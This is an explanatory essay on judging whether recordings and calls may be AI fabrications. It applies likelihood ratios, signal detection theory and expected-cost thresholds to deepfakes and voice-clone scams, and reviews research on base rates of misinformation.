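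This reply works well when the person sharing a recording belongs to a profession that can check the work and expel offenders. A phone scammer belongs to no such profession and has no reputation to lose. An honest bystander who films an arrest is also outside any such profession, so viewers who rely only on professional norms have little reason to believe the footage until a newsroom takes it up.

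Harris's reply in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict* is similar but gives more weight to the individual source. Harris says that video was never evidence on its own, since people could always slow footage down, hire a lookalike or put a false caption on a real clip. Its strength as evidence has depended on who shows it and in what context, just as a statement's depends on who makes it. The same clip is strong evidence from a reputable news organisation but weak evidence from an anonymous account, however realistic it looks. Harris accepts that people sometimes trust the wrong sources and that others refuse to trust good ones. For example, some people did not believe the footage of the first Moon landing even though widely trusted broadcasters had shown it.

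Harris's advice assumes the viewer knows who the source is and the source had some way of checking. A broadcaster that receives a clip from a stranger has the same problem as its audience, although it has more staff and time to investigate. The problem is worse in a phone call, because the grandmother trusts her grandson but identifies him by his voice, which a clone can imitate. She can follow Harris's advice only if she can identify the caller in some other way.

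Atencia-Linares and Artiga agree with Fallis that deepfakes reduce the information in photographs and videos, but deny that the threat is serious. They draw on biologists' work on animal signals, which mostly stay reliable although many animals could gain by cheating, and apply four safeguards to photography:

| What keeps signals honest | In animals | In photographs and video |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver want the same thing | Hungry chicks beg, and their parents want them fed | Families want albums that show what really happened |
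| The signal is physically hard to fake | A spider shows its weight by how it shakes a web | Polaroids leave little room for combining images |
| Faking costs more than honesty | Only a healthy bird can spare the pigment for bright colours | Manipulation takes extra skill, equipment and time |
| Others punish cheats | Rhesus monkeys harass those that find food and do not call | Newspapers and journals sanction people who alter images |

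The argument from cost has weakened badly since 2022. At that time, Atencia-Linares and Artiga could say that a convincing deepfake required a graphics processor, skill in editing and dubbing, and plenty of footage of two people who looked alike. Now video generators need only a written description, and voice cloning needs only a short clip. Faking a video of some events may now be cheaper than travelling to film them.

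The argument from shared interests applies to the family album but not to the scam call. It is doubtful even for some of the paper's own examples, such as eBay and Airbnb. A seller with a scratched table or a host with a damp bedroom has a reason to make the photo look better, and the buyer usually cannot check before paying. Punishment deters only people who can be identified and reached.

The paper's most useful point for a world where fakes are easy to make is that whether to keep trusting a signal depends on the harm of being fooled as well as the share of fakes. Some flowers look as if they have pollen when they don't. If an insect loses little from a wasted visit, it should keep visiting even when most of the flowers are fakes. But if some fake flowers eat insects, a few of them may be enough to keep it away.

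### When convincing and correct come apart

In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) extend the same mathematics from whether a recording is genuine to whether a scientific result is correct. They argue that developers train generative AI to produce output that people find plausible, and that truth is at best a by-product unless the training also includes some form of verification. A system trained without verification can produce convincing results whether or not they are right.

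Their main example is research that tries to reconstruct, from a brain scan, the picture a person was looking at. An image generator can produce a realistic picture even if the scan contributed almost nothing. Suppose that 95% of correct reconstructions look realistic, and so do 90% of spurious ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so realism is almost no evidence that the method works. A better test of the same reconstructions is whether they are good enough to identify the original picture among 100 candidates. If correct reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the time, the ratio is 90.

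Kamitani and Shirakawa also show that all the information about what the person saw comes from the scan, and that later processing can lose some of it but cannot add any. For the same reason, AI software that sharpens a blurred photograph of a burglar can make the face more convincing without adding evidence of who the burglar was.

Choosing the best of many attempts weakens the evidence further. If a spurious result looks convincing 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts looks convincing is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If 90% of correct results look convincing, the likelihood ratio falls from 45 to 2.7. A forger who makes 20 versions of a clip and releases only the best one gains the same advantage.

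Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore advise researchers to measure how often false items pass as real, by building cases that lack the effect but otherwise match the real ones and putting them through the whole procedure, including any selection of the best results. People who judge recordings can similarly mix known fakes into their material and count how many they accept. The experiments in the previous section made this kind of measurement. The table below gives the likelihood ratio in favour of "genuine" when a typical participant accepted an item, and applies it to material of which 20% is fabricated.

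| Material | Genuine items accepted | Fakes accepted | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an accepted item is fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits (Kim and colleagues) | 86% | 15% | 5.7 | 4% |
| Everyday images, original files (Li and colleagues) | 82% | 35% | 2.3 | 10% |
| News-type images, original files (Li and colleagues) | 84% | 54% | 1.6 | 14% |
| Voice clones, single clean sentences (Lavan and colleagues) | 62% | 58% | 1.1 | 19% |
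| News-type images after sharing through apps (Li and colleagues) | 79% | 77% | 1.0 | 20% |

Such a figure holds only for the fakes in the test. If those fakes are older or less carefully chosen than the ones people meet in practice, the test will make a convincing appearance seem more informative than it is. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend stating which false items were used to get a result. They also acknowledge that in some fields nobody can build a clean set of false cases, and that their argument is ordinary Bayesian reasoning applied to a new problem.

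### Evidence that does not depend on realism

Some evidence, such as the record of where a recording came from, keeps its value even if a fake looks and sounds perfect. Nixon, for example, could not plausibly disown a tape from his own office. Courts and camera makers have formal rules and standards for such records, but anyone can ask who first posted a clip and whether that person has the original file.

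Events also leave physical traces. A car crash leaves a damaged car, and an arrest leaves an entry in the jail's records. A forger who can generate a perfect video of either event would still have to damage a real car or get into the jail's computer. Faking these traces remains difficult, although faking images and sound now takes little effort.

The content of a recording suggests what a forger would gain from it. Rini, who is no admirer of Trump, writes that she would seriously doubt a tape that seemed to catch him colluding with Russian agents, because so many people would have a motive to make one. But a motive only makes a fake more likely and can't show that a particular tape is fake, and the person on the tape has a motive to deny it. The recordings people most want to forge are often also the ones that matter most if genuine.

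Finally, other people may have seen or filmed the same event. Two witnesses can be much better than one, but only if their errors are independent. Suppose a viewer thinks an accusation is 1% likely to be true, then sees a video with a likelihood ratio of 10. The probability rises to about 9%. A second video with the same ratio, from someone who had no contact with the person who supplied the first, multiplies the odds by 10 again and raises the probability to about 50%. But if anyone who forged the first video would also have forged the second, the second adds no evidence and the probability stays at about 9%.

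Videos of an event may agree because honest witnesses filmed the same thing or because a forger planned them to match, and agreement alone does not show which. Harris warns that generative AI could mass-produce consistent videos of an event that never happened. The videos from two angles that settled the dispute in 2016 would prove less today unless the reporters could also show that different people had filmed them.

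Dependence can be partial. Kamitani and Shirakawa give a formula for the simple case in which any two of n pieces of evidence have errors with the same correlation, ρ:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If pieces of evidence have a correlation of only 0.1, 100 of them count as about 9 independent pieces and 1,000 as about 10, and the total never exceeds 10 however many are added. A hundred accounts that repost one clip, or several news sites that rely on one agency's report, may therefore be little better evidence than a single source.

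The finance worker in Hong Kong saw several familiar colleagues on the video call, and each may have made the others seem more credible. But they all came from the same criminals, so together they were no stronger evidence than one would have been. Independence also matters when a grandmother checks on her grandson. If she calls a number the caller gave her, the scammer may answer again in the same voice, but to answer the number she has always used for her grandson, the scammer would also need to have taken over his phone.

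## How to set the threshold for doubt

When a grandmother gets a call that may be fake, her best response depends on both how likely it is to be fake and how much harm each mistake would do. A small chance of losing her savings may matter more than a large chance of offending her grandson.

### Comparing the two expected costs

Suppose first that she has only two choices. She can treat the call as fabricated and refuse to pay ("reject"), or treat it as genuine and pay ("accept"). Let q be the probability that the call is fabricated, given everything she has heard. Rejecting is a mistake only if the call is genuine, and accepting is a mistake only if it is fabricated, so:

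expected cost of rejecting = (1 − q) × cost of a false alarm

expected cost of accepting = q × cost of a miss

She should reject when rejecting has the lower expected cost, which is when:

q / (1 − q) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The left side is the posterior odds of fabrication. By Bayes' rule, these odds are p/(1 − p) times the likelihood ratio, where p is the base rate. Dividing both sides by p/(1 − p) gives the rule for the evidence itself. She should reject when:

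likelihood ratio > β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The threshold β* ("beta star") is high when fakes are rare or false alarms are expensive, and low when misses are expensive.

These equations assign no cost to correct decisions, but they also work when correct decisions have a cost. In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy derives the rule with a separate value for each of the four outcomes and finds that only two differences between those values matter. The cost of a false alarm is how much worse it is to reject a genuine call than to accept it, and the cost of a miss is how much worse it is to accept a fabricated call than to reject it.

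The grandmother should reject when q, the probability of a fake, is greater than the harm from a false alarm divided by the combined harm from a false alarm and a miss. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 9% if a miss does 10 times as much harm as a false alarm, and to 1% if it does 99 times as much. McKay and Efferson (2010) point out in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that most of this fall comes at the lower ratios, so even a modest difference in harm can change the best decision.

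Doctors use the same formula when they suspect tuberculosis and have no further test available. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews five studies of how probable the disease should be before a doctor treats it. Calculations from the expected harms put the threshold at about 2–3%, but most doctors say they would treat only if the probability was at least 20–50%. One possible reason is that doctors feel worse about a death they cause by treating than about one they allow by not treating. In a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, including regret and the cost of treatment raised the calculated threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%. People who turn away a real relative may feel similar regret, and they have to decide whether to count it as one of the harms.

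### From the rule to a cut-off

If the evidence for genuine and fabricated items follows two bell curves with the same standard deviation, the rule gives an exact position for the criterion. Measure the criterion, c, from the midpoint between the two averages, as before. A call at that point lies c + d′/2 above the average genuine call and c − d′/2 above the average fabricated one. The likelihood ratio is the height of the "fabricated" curve there divided by the height of the "genuine" curve:

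exp[−(c − d′/2)²/2] / exp[−(c + d′/2)²/2] = exp(d′ × c)

Setting this equal to β* and taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

c* = ln β* / d′

If a judge has Ruth's sensitivity, a d′ of 1.37, 2% of calls are fabricated, and the two errors are equally bad, then β* is 98/2 = 49, its logarithm is 3.89, and c* is about 2.84. A judge who uses this criterion trusts almost every caller and catches only about 1.5% of the fakes. Of 10,000 calls, 200 are fabricated, and the judge rejects about 3 of those along with 2 genuine calls. That makes 199 errors, compared with 200 for someone who believes every caller. Ruth's ability to detect fakes is therefore almost no help at this base rate when the errors are equally bad.

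Now suppose a miss is 49 times as harmful as a false alarm. Then β* is 1 and c* is 0. The judge catches 75% of the fakes, or about 150 of the 200, but also rejects about 2,400 of the 9,800 genuine calls. There are about 16 false alarms for every hit and more than 12 times as many errors as before. The total harm is still half what it would be with the trusting criterion, because the judge avoids about 150 misses.

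People who tune detection software often make an unstated assumption about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes choosing a detector's threshold by "balanced accuracy", the average of the hit rate and the share of genuine images accepted. In theory, this gives a threshold of β = 1 whatever the base rate. When 2% of images are fabricated, that threshold is best only if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. According to the paper, the right threshold depends on the use. Fraud screeners may tolerate many false alarms, while people who authenticate art may need to keep them very rare, because each one wrongly labels an artist's work as synthetic.

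Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *“Utilizing” Signal Detection Theory*, show that the most accurate judges may not do best when some errors are worse than others. They analysed an experiment in which 67 people earned or lost points by judging whether faces were angry, with a relatively large penalty for missing an angry face. Participants who were more inclined to answer "angry" got fewer faces right but earned more points. Lynn and Barrett also cite evidence that people adapt more easily to base rates than to the consequences of errors. According to Landy, people typically move their threshold in the right direction when either changes, but not far enough.

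### When looking harder is useless

Because the formula for c* divides by d′, a judge who is worse at telling items apart should use a more extreme criterion. Lynn and Barrett compare this to crossing a cluttered room, which people do more slowly in the dark even though there are just as many obstacles and stepping on one hurts just as much. In their data, people who were worse at reading the faces tended to use more extreme criteria, but the correlation was only 0.26 when costs were the reason to lean one way, compared with 0.48 when the base rate was the reason.

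The table shows what the best judge does at four levels of sensitivity (d′) when 2% of items are fabricated. The last two levels are those found earlier for everyday AI video and short voice clones.

| d′ | Fakes rejected if a miss costs 10 times as much | Genuine items rejected | Fakes rejected if a miss costs 500 times as much | Genuine items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.56 | 75% | 3% | 99% | 35% |
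| 1.37 | 32% | 3% | 99% | 84% |
| 0.66 | 2% | 0.3% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

At a d′ of 0.66, the best judge already accepts or rejects almost everything. When d′ reaches zero, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every item, so no detail of how an item looks or sounds should affect the decision. The rule becomes:

reject everything of this kind if p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss); otherwise accept everything

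When d′ is zero, looking harder only takes time, and moderate suspicion doesn't help either. Suppose again that 2% of items are fabricated and a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $1, accepting everything costs an average of $0.20 per item and rejecting everything costs $0.98. Someone who rejects half the items on a vague feeling pays $0.59, the average of the two. No other mix of accepting and rejecting can have an expected cost below $0.20 either, because the rejected items are no more likely to be fabricated than the accepted ones.

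A judge who has to accept or reject everything of one kind can define the kinds by anything other than appearance. When a caller sounds like her grandson, a grandmother can accept every call in which he wants to chat and reject every call in which he wants gift cards. The two kinds of call can deserve opposite treatment because they differ in how often the caller is an impostor and in how much harm a mistake does.

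### Checking as a third choice

So far the judge has had to accept or reject, but often the judge can also verify first. Suppose that 1% of the calls a grandmother receives asking for money in her grandson's voice are fabricated, that believing a scammer would cost her $20,000, and that refusing her real grandson would do $200 worth of harm. Hanging up and calling the number she has always used for him would take a few minutes of her time, worth perhaps $2. Assume for now that this always tells her whether the call was real. These figures are invented to show how the three choices compare.

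| Choice | Expected cost | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | p × cost of a miss | 1% × $20,000 = $200 |
| Reject | (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm | 99% × $200 = $198 |
| Call back | Cost of the check | $2 |

If the grandmother couldn't call back, accepting and rejecting would be nearly tied. She should switch from accepting to rejecting at a base rate of 200/20,200, or 0.99%, so a tiny change in her estimate of p would reverse her decision. But the difference between accepting and rejecting is only $2, while calling back saves her $196.

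A check that is always right is worthwhile when it costs less than both p × the cost of a miss and (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, where p is the base rate of fabrication. For the grandmother, calling back is the best choice at any base rate between 0.01% and 99%, so she hardly needs to know how common such scams are. If reaching her grandson took trouble worth $50, calling back would still be best between 0.25% and 75%.

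An evolutionary model in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* separates the two questions similarly. The best bias depends on the difference between the losses from the two errors, while the best amount of effort to put into telling situations apart depends on their sum. The model weights each loss by how often the situation occurs and puts it on a logarithmic scale. The grandmother's weighted losses, $200 and $198, are almost equal, so she has little reason to lean either way, but both are large, so she has good reason to find out who is calling.

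Sometimes the evidence is informative enough to make a check unnecessary. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies people who use AI language models and can verify an answer in two ways. An easy automatic check gives a score for how likely the answer is to be correct, while a more demanding check, such as careful human inspection, establishes whether it is. If the scores are accurate as probabilities, the best policy is to accept answers that score above an upper threshold, reject those below a lower one, and use the demanding check in between. At every score, this policy picks the option with the lowest expected loss, counting the effort of checking as a loss. For the grandmother, it would mean paying without a check only if the probability of fabrication was below 0.01%, and refusing without one only if it was above 99%.

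Kiyani and colleagues also describe a score that always equals the overall share of correct answers. It is accurate on average but useless, because every answer gets the same treatment, as every call does when d′ is zero.

A needless check does less harm than a needless refusal, so it takes less suspicion to justify a check. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026) applies this idea to software that screens AI-generated video for harmful content. A quick score from inside the generator determines when to run a slower, more accurate detector on the finished frames. A false alarm from the quick score leads to one extra check instead of a blocked video, so the operator can set a much lower threshold for it. In the phone example, the threshold for action falls from about 1% to 0.01% if the grandmother calls back instead of refusing.

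The video system still misses any harmful content that the low-compute score fails to flag. Someone who calls back only when a voice sounds odd has the same problem. If clones sound as natural as real voices, she will be no more likely to check a fabricated call than a genuine one, and she will pay most of the scammers without checking. She would do better to call back about every request for money above a certain amount.

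People who only vouch for content may also be able to say nothing. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) describes software that either certifies an image as authentic or abstains. The software certifies only on strong evidence, because a wrong certificate makes a fake more believable, while an abstention just leaves the image unlabeled. A reader who is unsure about a photograph can likewise decline to share it. The grandmother can't abstain, because if she does nothing, her grandson doesn't get the money.

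### When the check can be wrong

A grandson may not answer his phone, and a criminal may have taken over his number. If a check can make mistakes, its expected cost has two more parts:

cost of the check + p × share of fakes it passes × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × share of genuine items it rejects × cost of a false alarm

*PA-User* (2026), which simulates how people deal with AI-generated content, assumes that a check is right 92% of the time. If the grandmother's check is wrong for 8% of fabricated calls and 8% of genuine ones, she pays $2 for the call, and the expected cost is $16 for misses and about $16 for false alarms. That totals $34, which is much more than $2 but far less than the $198 refusing would cost her.

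The check's errors have a larger effect on the range of base rates in which checking is worthwhile, narrowing it to between about 0.1% and 10%. Below 0.1%, so few calls are fabricated that she does better to accept them all than to let the check reject 8% of the genuine ones. Above 10%, so many are fabricated that she should refuse even if the check finds nothing wrong. Doctors call these limits the test threshold and the test-treatment threshold. In an example from De Rooij and colleagues, doctors' answers to hypothetical cases implied that, without a test, they would treat a stable hospital patient with HIV for tuberculosis when its probability was about 80%. With a fast genetic test available, testing made sense between 8% and 97%.

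A bad check can be worse than none. If the grandmother calls a number that the caller gave her, a scammer will answer again, so every fake passes. Her expected cost is then $202, which is $2 more than if she had believed the call straight away.

Checking can also become more burdensome the more often someone does it. The simulated users in *PA-User* have limited effort, and each check leaves less for later items. Someone who receives one urgent request a year can check it thoroughly, but for someone who receives 50 a day, checking one means that others go unchecked.

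### Smoke detectors and evolved caution

Engineers make smoke detectors that sometimes react to burnt toast, because a needless alarm does much less harm than an undetected fire. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses this comparison to explain why the body's defences, such as pain, vomiting and panic, so often occur when there is no danger. Suppose an animal uses 100 calories by fleeing from a noise, but loses 10,000 if it stays and the noise comes from a lion. If fleeing always works, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%.

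The formula looks different from the one above because fleeing burns 100 calories even when there is a lion. A miss is therefore 9,900 calories worse than a hit, and 100/(100 + 9,900) is again 1%.

Nesse concludes that 99% of responses will be false alarms, but this is strictly true only for noises right at the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from a lion, so the share of false alarms among all responses will be lower. It can still be very high, and Nesse recalls in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he could not at first believe his own calculations.

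Nesse limits the principle to defences that do little harm compared with the harm they prevent, so it supports frequent suspicion of fakes only when doubting something genuine does much less harm than trusting a fake. In the phone example, a grandmother who refused 99 real requests for every scam would do $19,800 worth of harm, or $200 per refusal, to avoid a loss of $20,000. That is barely worthwhile, and it would be a mistake if each refusal did $300 worth of harm.

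The threshold also depends on how well the defence works. If fleeing saved the animal only half the time, the chance of a lion would have to be above 2% to justify fleeing. A person who refuses to believe a fabricated video may gain little if everyone else believes it.

The principle also assumes there is no time to find out more. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* recounts another example from Nesse and colleagues, in which an impala hears a sound behind a bush that is too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be clearly a lion. The impala could investigate, but the delay might kill it. A grandmother usually does have time to call back, so she can be as alert as the impala and still check before she acts. Scammers who insist that she pay at once are trying to take that time away.

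Finally, Nesse's calculation treats every false alarm as doing the same amount of harm. People who hear a smoke alarm every time they make toast may take out the battery, and then the next fire goes undetected. Similarly, people could start ignoring warnings about fakes if false alarms are frequent, and then miss the fakes that are correctly flagged.

Psychologists have applied the same reasoning to human judgment. In *Error Management Theory*, Haselton and Buss (2000) propose that natural selection favours mental rules that lean towards the less harmful error, even if those rules make more errors overall. According to Johnson (2013), such a bias is beneficial when people cannot predict the true probabilities precisely and one error does more harm than the other.

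In one example, Haselton and Buss proposed that women evolved to be sceptical of men's commitment, because trusting a man who then left used to harm a woman more than doubting one who would have stayed. In a study of 217 students, women agreed more strongly than men did that men avoid commitment, averaging 4.5 and 4.0 respectively on a seven-point scale. The result fits the theory but doesn't show that the women were wrong, since the study compared their ratings with men's opinions of other men and didn't measure commitment directly. The theory also implies that a bias should change when the harm from each kind of error changes. For instance, Haselton and Buss predicted that men who overestimate women's sexual interest would not do so with their own sisters, and they reported evidence of this in a second study.

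McKay and Efferson object that the theory often confuses cautious behaviour with false belief. A person who acts on a 1% chance of disaster will raise many false alarms even if she knows the exact odds. Unless the theory also shows that people's beliefs are distorted, they argue, it reduces to a version of ordinary expected-utility theory. The grandmother can be 99% sure that she is talking to her grandson and still call him back. If she instead persuaded herself that the caller was probably a criminal, she would be counting the harm of a miss twice, once in her belief and again in her threshold. She might also treat her grandson as a suspect in matters where a mistake would do her no harm.

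Later work supports part of this objection. In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) used a model and an experiment. They found that when one error currently has worse consequences than another, people make the less harmful error more often to avoid the worse one. In the model, a cognitive bias could distort beliefs, but beliefs often still moved in the correct direction unless the bias was strong. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson argues that error management also fails to explain unrealistic optimism, because it fits the existing data poorly and some evidence contradicts it.

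Evolved instincts are a poor guide to how suspicious to be of possible AI fakes, because voice cloning is too recent for natural selection to have adjusted anyone's caution to it. People who are too trusting or too suspicious of a familiar voice have to correct for this by estimating how likely a fake is today and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Where the simple model breaks down

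The rule depends on p, which people rarely know. For a single decision, an average of the values they consider possible, weighted by how likely each one is, is enough, because the expected loss from each choice changes linearly with p. If the grandmother thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3.9%, she should decide as if it were 2%.

Uncertainty about p causes larger errors when a judge relies on appearance and is bad at judging by it. If fakes are rare and the estimate of p is too low by a factor of 10, the criterion calculated from it is off by about 2.3/d′. The error is 0.9 for Lena, whose d′ is 2.56, and 1.7 for Ruth, but 23 for someone listening to short voice clones, which is enough to make the difference between accepting everything and rejecting everything.

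Someone who makes many similar decisions can learn from random checks. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm runs the expensive check on a small random share of the answers it would otherwise accept or reject without one. If it checked only doubtful answers, it would never detect the bad answers it accepted with high scores.

The probability of fabrication may also depend on the stakes. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes the standard medical model, in which probabilities and values are independent, from cases where they are not. Scammers have more reason to ask for $20,000 than for $20, so a grandmother who applies the average rate of fake calls to every request will underestimate the danger of a large request and overestimate the danger of a small one.

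The two errors may also harm different people. The grandmother loses the $20,000 if she believes a scammer, but her grandson spends the night in a cell if she doesn't believe him. If he would put that harm at $5,000 instead of $200, the threshold for refusing rises from 1% to 20%. If she ignores the harm to him, the threshold falls to zero, and she should refuse every call. The formula works with any of these figures, so whoever uses it has to decide separately whose harm to count. Much of the wider harm of distrust also falls on people who take no part in the decision.

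A more technical weakness of the formula for c* is that it assumes equal standard deviations. Landy explains that if one kind of item varies more than the other, the two bell curves cross twice and the best judge needs two cut-offs. Suppose that genuine calls vary a great deal, because of bad lines, colds and real panic, while clones all sound much alike. On a scale of how wrong a call sounds, genuine calls have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and clones have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With a β* of 1, the judge should reject calls between about 0.4 and 2.3 and accept all the others. The judge should accept a call that scores 3, even though it sounds terrible, because such a score is about 17 times as probable from a real relative as from a clone.

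For the same reason, a d′ of zero from one pair of rates does not prove that examining the content is useless. If clones and genuine calls sounded equally wrong on average but clones varied less, a judge with a cut-off at the average would reject half of each and have a d′ of zero. Yet calls that sounded unusually good or bad would still be more likely to be genuine than calls near the average. Comparing the likelihood ratio with β* works for curves of any shape, and only the formula for c* requires bell curves of equal width.

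The threshold is hardest to set when losses are rare but enormous. The finance worker in Hong Kong paid out about $25.6 million. If one such request in 100,000 is fabricated, the expected cost of accepting one is $256. At one in 10,000, the expected cost is $2,560, and at one in a million, it is about $26. A firm that would lose $500 by refusing a genuine request can't tell whether to refuse, because nobody can measure such small probabilities well. But a reliable check that costs $20 is worthwhile at all three rates.

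Measuring expected cost in dollars also makes a loss of $20,000 exactly 100 times as bad as a loss of $200. For someone with $25,000 in savings, the larger loss is probably more than 100 times as bad. Economists often assume that losing the same percentage of one's wealth always hurts equally. On that assumption, if refusing her grandson feels as bad to her as losing $200 of her savings, losing $20,000 is about 200 times as bad, and her threshold for refusing falls from 1% to 0.5%. If the scam would take everything she has, the same assumption makes the harm of a miss infinite, and she would have to refuse every request that had any chance of being fake, which nobody could do in practice. A more practical response is to limit the possible loss, for example by asking her bank to cap what she can send in one day. With a $1,000 cap and no further payments to the same caller, a miss costs at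 most $1,000, and the threshold for refusing her grandson rises from about 1% to about 17%.

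## How common fabrication is, and whether people take it into account

Whether to accept, reject or check an item depends partly on the base rate, p. Published estimates of how much of what people see is false or fake range from about 0.1% to 50%, mainly because they measure different things. None of them covers urgent phone calls from relatives.

### What the published shares count

The lowest figures come from studies of news. *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) collects estimates of how much misinformation people consume in the United States and Europe. Misinformation made up 0.7–6% of online news consumption in the United States, 4–5% in France, about 1% in Germany and 0.1% in Britain. It made up 0.15% of Americans' overall media diet.

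Most of these studies classified sources instead of stories. If a website regularly published false, deceptive, low-quality or extremely partisan news, everything on it counted as misinformation, including accurate articles. A false story in a respected newspaper counted as reliable. The estimates also leave out people's own posts, group chats and memes, and Acerbi and colleagues warn that they may not hold in poorer parts of the world. All of them predate the generators that now produce the most convincing fakes. They give a reasonable idea of how often people read unreliable websites, but are a poor guide to how many pictures in a family group chat are fabricated.

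Fact-checkers have newer and much higher figures. AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of what the British charity Full Fact checks, according to its article *What's the harm?* (2026). The article, by O'Leary, describes a study of 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that people had seen tens of millions of times. Full Fact suspected AI in four of the fact checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025, a comparison that its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) presents as anecdotal.

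Fact-checkers pick claims that look doubtful and could matter, so a quarter of the claims they examine can't be read as a quarter of what people see. Illness is likewise more common in a hospital than in the town around it.

The highest estimate comes from Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation and a co-author of one of the voice-clone studies described earlier. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported in October 2026 that he estimates half of widely viewed internet content is fake.

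Farid's estimate may be compatible with much lower ones, because it covers only "widely viewed" content, and fabricated posts may spread more than genuine ones. If 2% of new posts were fabricated, and a fabricated post were 50 times as likely as a genuine one to reach a million people, about half of the posts that reached a million people would be fabricated. In that case, p should be about 50% for a viral clip but 2% for a neighbour's holiday photographs. The estimate also depends on what counts as "fake". A count that includes every AI-made cartoon will be much higher than a count of items meant to deceive.

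| Class of item | Share | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Americans' online news, studies up to 2022 | 0.7–6% misinformation | Classifies whole websites |
| British online news, studies up to 2022 | 0.1% misinformation | Classifies whole websites |
| Claims that Full Fact checked, 2026 | Nearly 25% AI-made and false | Fact-checkers choose doubtful claims |
| Widely viewed internet content, Farid's estimate, 2026 | 50% fake | "Fake" may include harmless AI content |

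### AI-made and deceptive

Many AI-made items deceive nobody, and people often deceive without using AI. For example, a real photograph of a flood becomes misleading when someone gives it the wrong date. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) reports Full Fact's finding that misleading uses of genuine information are more common than outright fabrication. Confirming that a picture came from a camera therefore rules out fabrication, but not the more common problem of a genuine picture being used misleadingly.

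Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, analysed 91,452 misleading posts that X users had flagged through Community Notes. The AI-generated posts were more often about entertaining subjects than the others.

It is easy to confuse the share of false items that are AI-made with the share of AI-made items that are false. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are misleading and that AI made 25 of those 100, which is close to Full Fact's proportion. How suspicious a reader should be of an AI-made post depends on how many AI-made posts there are in total:

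| AI-made posts among the 10,000 | AI-made posts that mislead | Other posts that mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Learning that AI made a post is a serious warning in the first row but slightly reassuring in the second. As people use AI for more ordinary purposes, such as illustrating a recipe or tidying a photograph, signs of AI become weaker evidence of deception, even if the number of deceptive posts is rising.

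### Requests for money

An urgent request for money is much more likely to be fabricated than an average post. Crime statistics can't show exactly what share of these requests are fabricated, because they include only the frauds that victims report and don't include genuine requests. But the share can be high even if few people ever hear from a scammer, because genuine urgent requests for money are rare too.

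Suppose that in one year, 50 of every 10,000 grandparents receive a call from a scammer posing as a grandchild who urgently needs money, and 200 receive a genuine call of this kind. Then p, the share of these calls that are fabricated, is 50/250, or 20%, even though 99.5% of grandparents received no fabricated call that year.

The grandmother can narrow the class further by what the caller asks for. Suppose 30 of the 50 scammers and 2 of the 200 real grandchildren ask for gift cards. Then 30 of the 32 calls asking for gift cards are fabricated (94%), compared with 20 of the other 218 (9%). Some kinds of message are almost always fabricated, such as an email from a stranger about a lottery the reader never entered.

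Choosing a narrower class is equivalent to applying Bayes' rule to an extra piece of evidence. The demand for gift cards has a likelihood ratio of 60% divided by 1%, or 60, which turns prior odds of 1 to 4 into 15 to 1, or 94% again. The grandmother should use only one of these methods, because once she has used the gift cards to choose the class, they give her no further reason for suspicion.

Nobody can narrow the class indefinitely, because the more closely it matches the call in question, the fewer past calls there are to estimate p from. No grandmother has a record of 250 calls, so she has to use a rough figure from people who see many cases and then consider how her call differs from those.

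### What people think the share is

Without counts, people rely on impressions. Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, described an earlier study of Facebook to 295 US adults and asked them to guess its findings. On average, they guessed that 47% of users had shared false news, while the study had found 8.5%. They also guessed that 36.5% had shared ten or more false articles, when fewer than 0.5% had.

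The same people guessed that 38% of Reddit accounts had posted a severely abusive comment within 18 months, when the true figure was 3%. But they also guessed that those accounts produced 38% of Reddit's content, which was close to the true 33%. They seem to have had a fair idea of the volume but to have greatly overestimated how many people produced it.

Being good at recognising the items did not make people's estimates accurate. In a second study, 185 people tried to pick out the comments that the Reddit researchers' software had classed as abusive. They did this well (average d′ = 2.45) and with almost no bias towards either answer (average c = 0.02), but they still guessed that 45% of accounts had posted such comments.

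Lee and colleagues suggest several causes, including that people tend to pull their estimates of any small share towards the middle and that news coverage makes the behaviour of a harmful minority especially noticeable.

In the Reddit case people were nearly right about volume, so these results do not establish that people overestimate the share of false *posts*. Overestimating the share of users who post false news matters when judging a stranger. Someone who thinks 47% of users share false news would put the odds that an unfamiliar account has done so at almost 1 to 1, while the measured figure gives odds of about 1 to 11. Even the lower figure is a poor guide to whether the account's next post will be false, because it includes everyone who shared a false story once.

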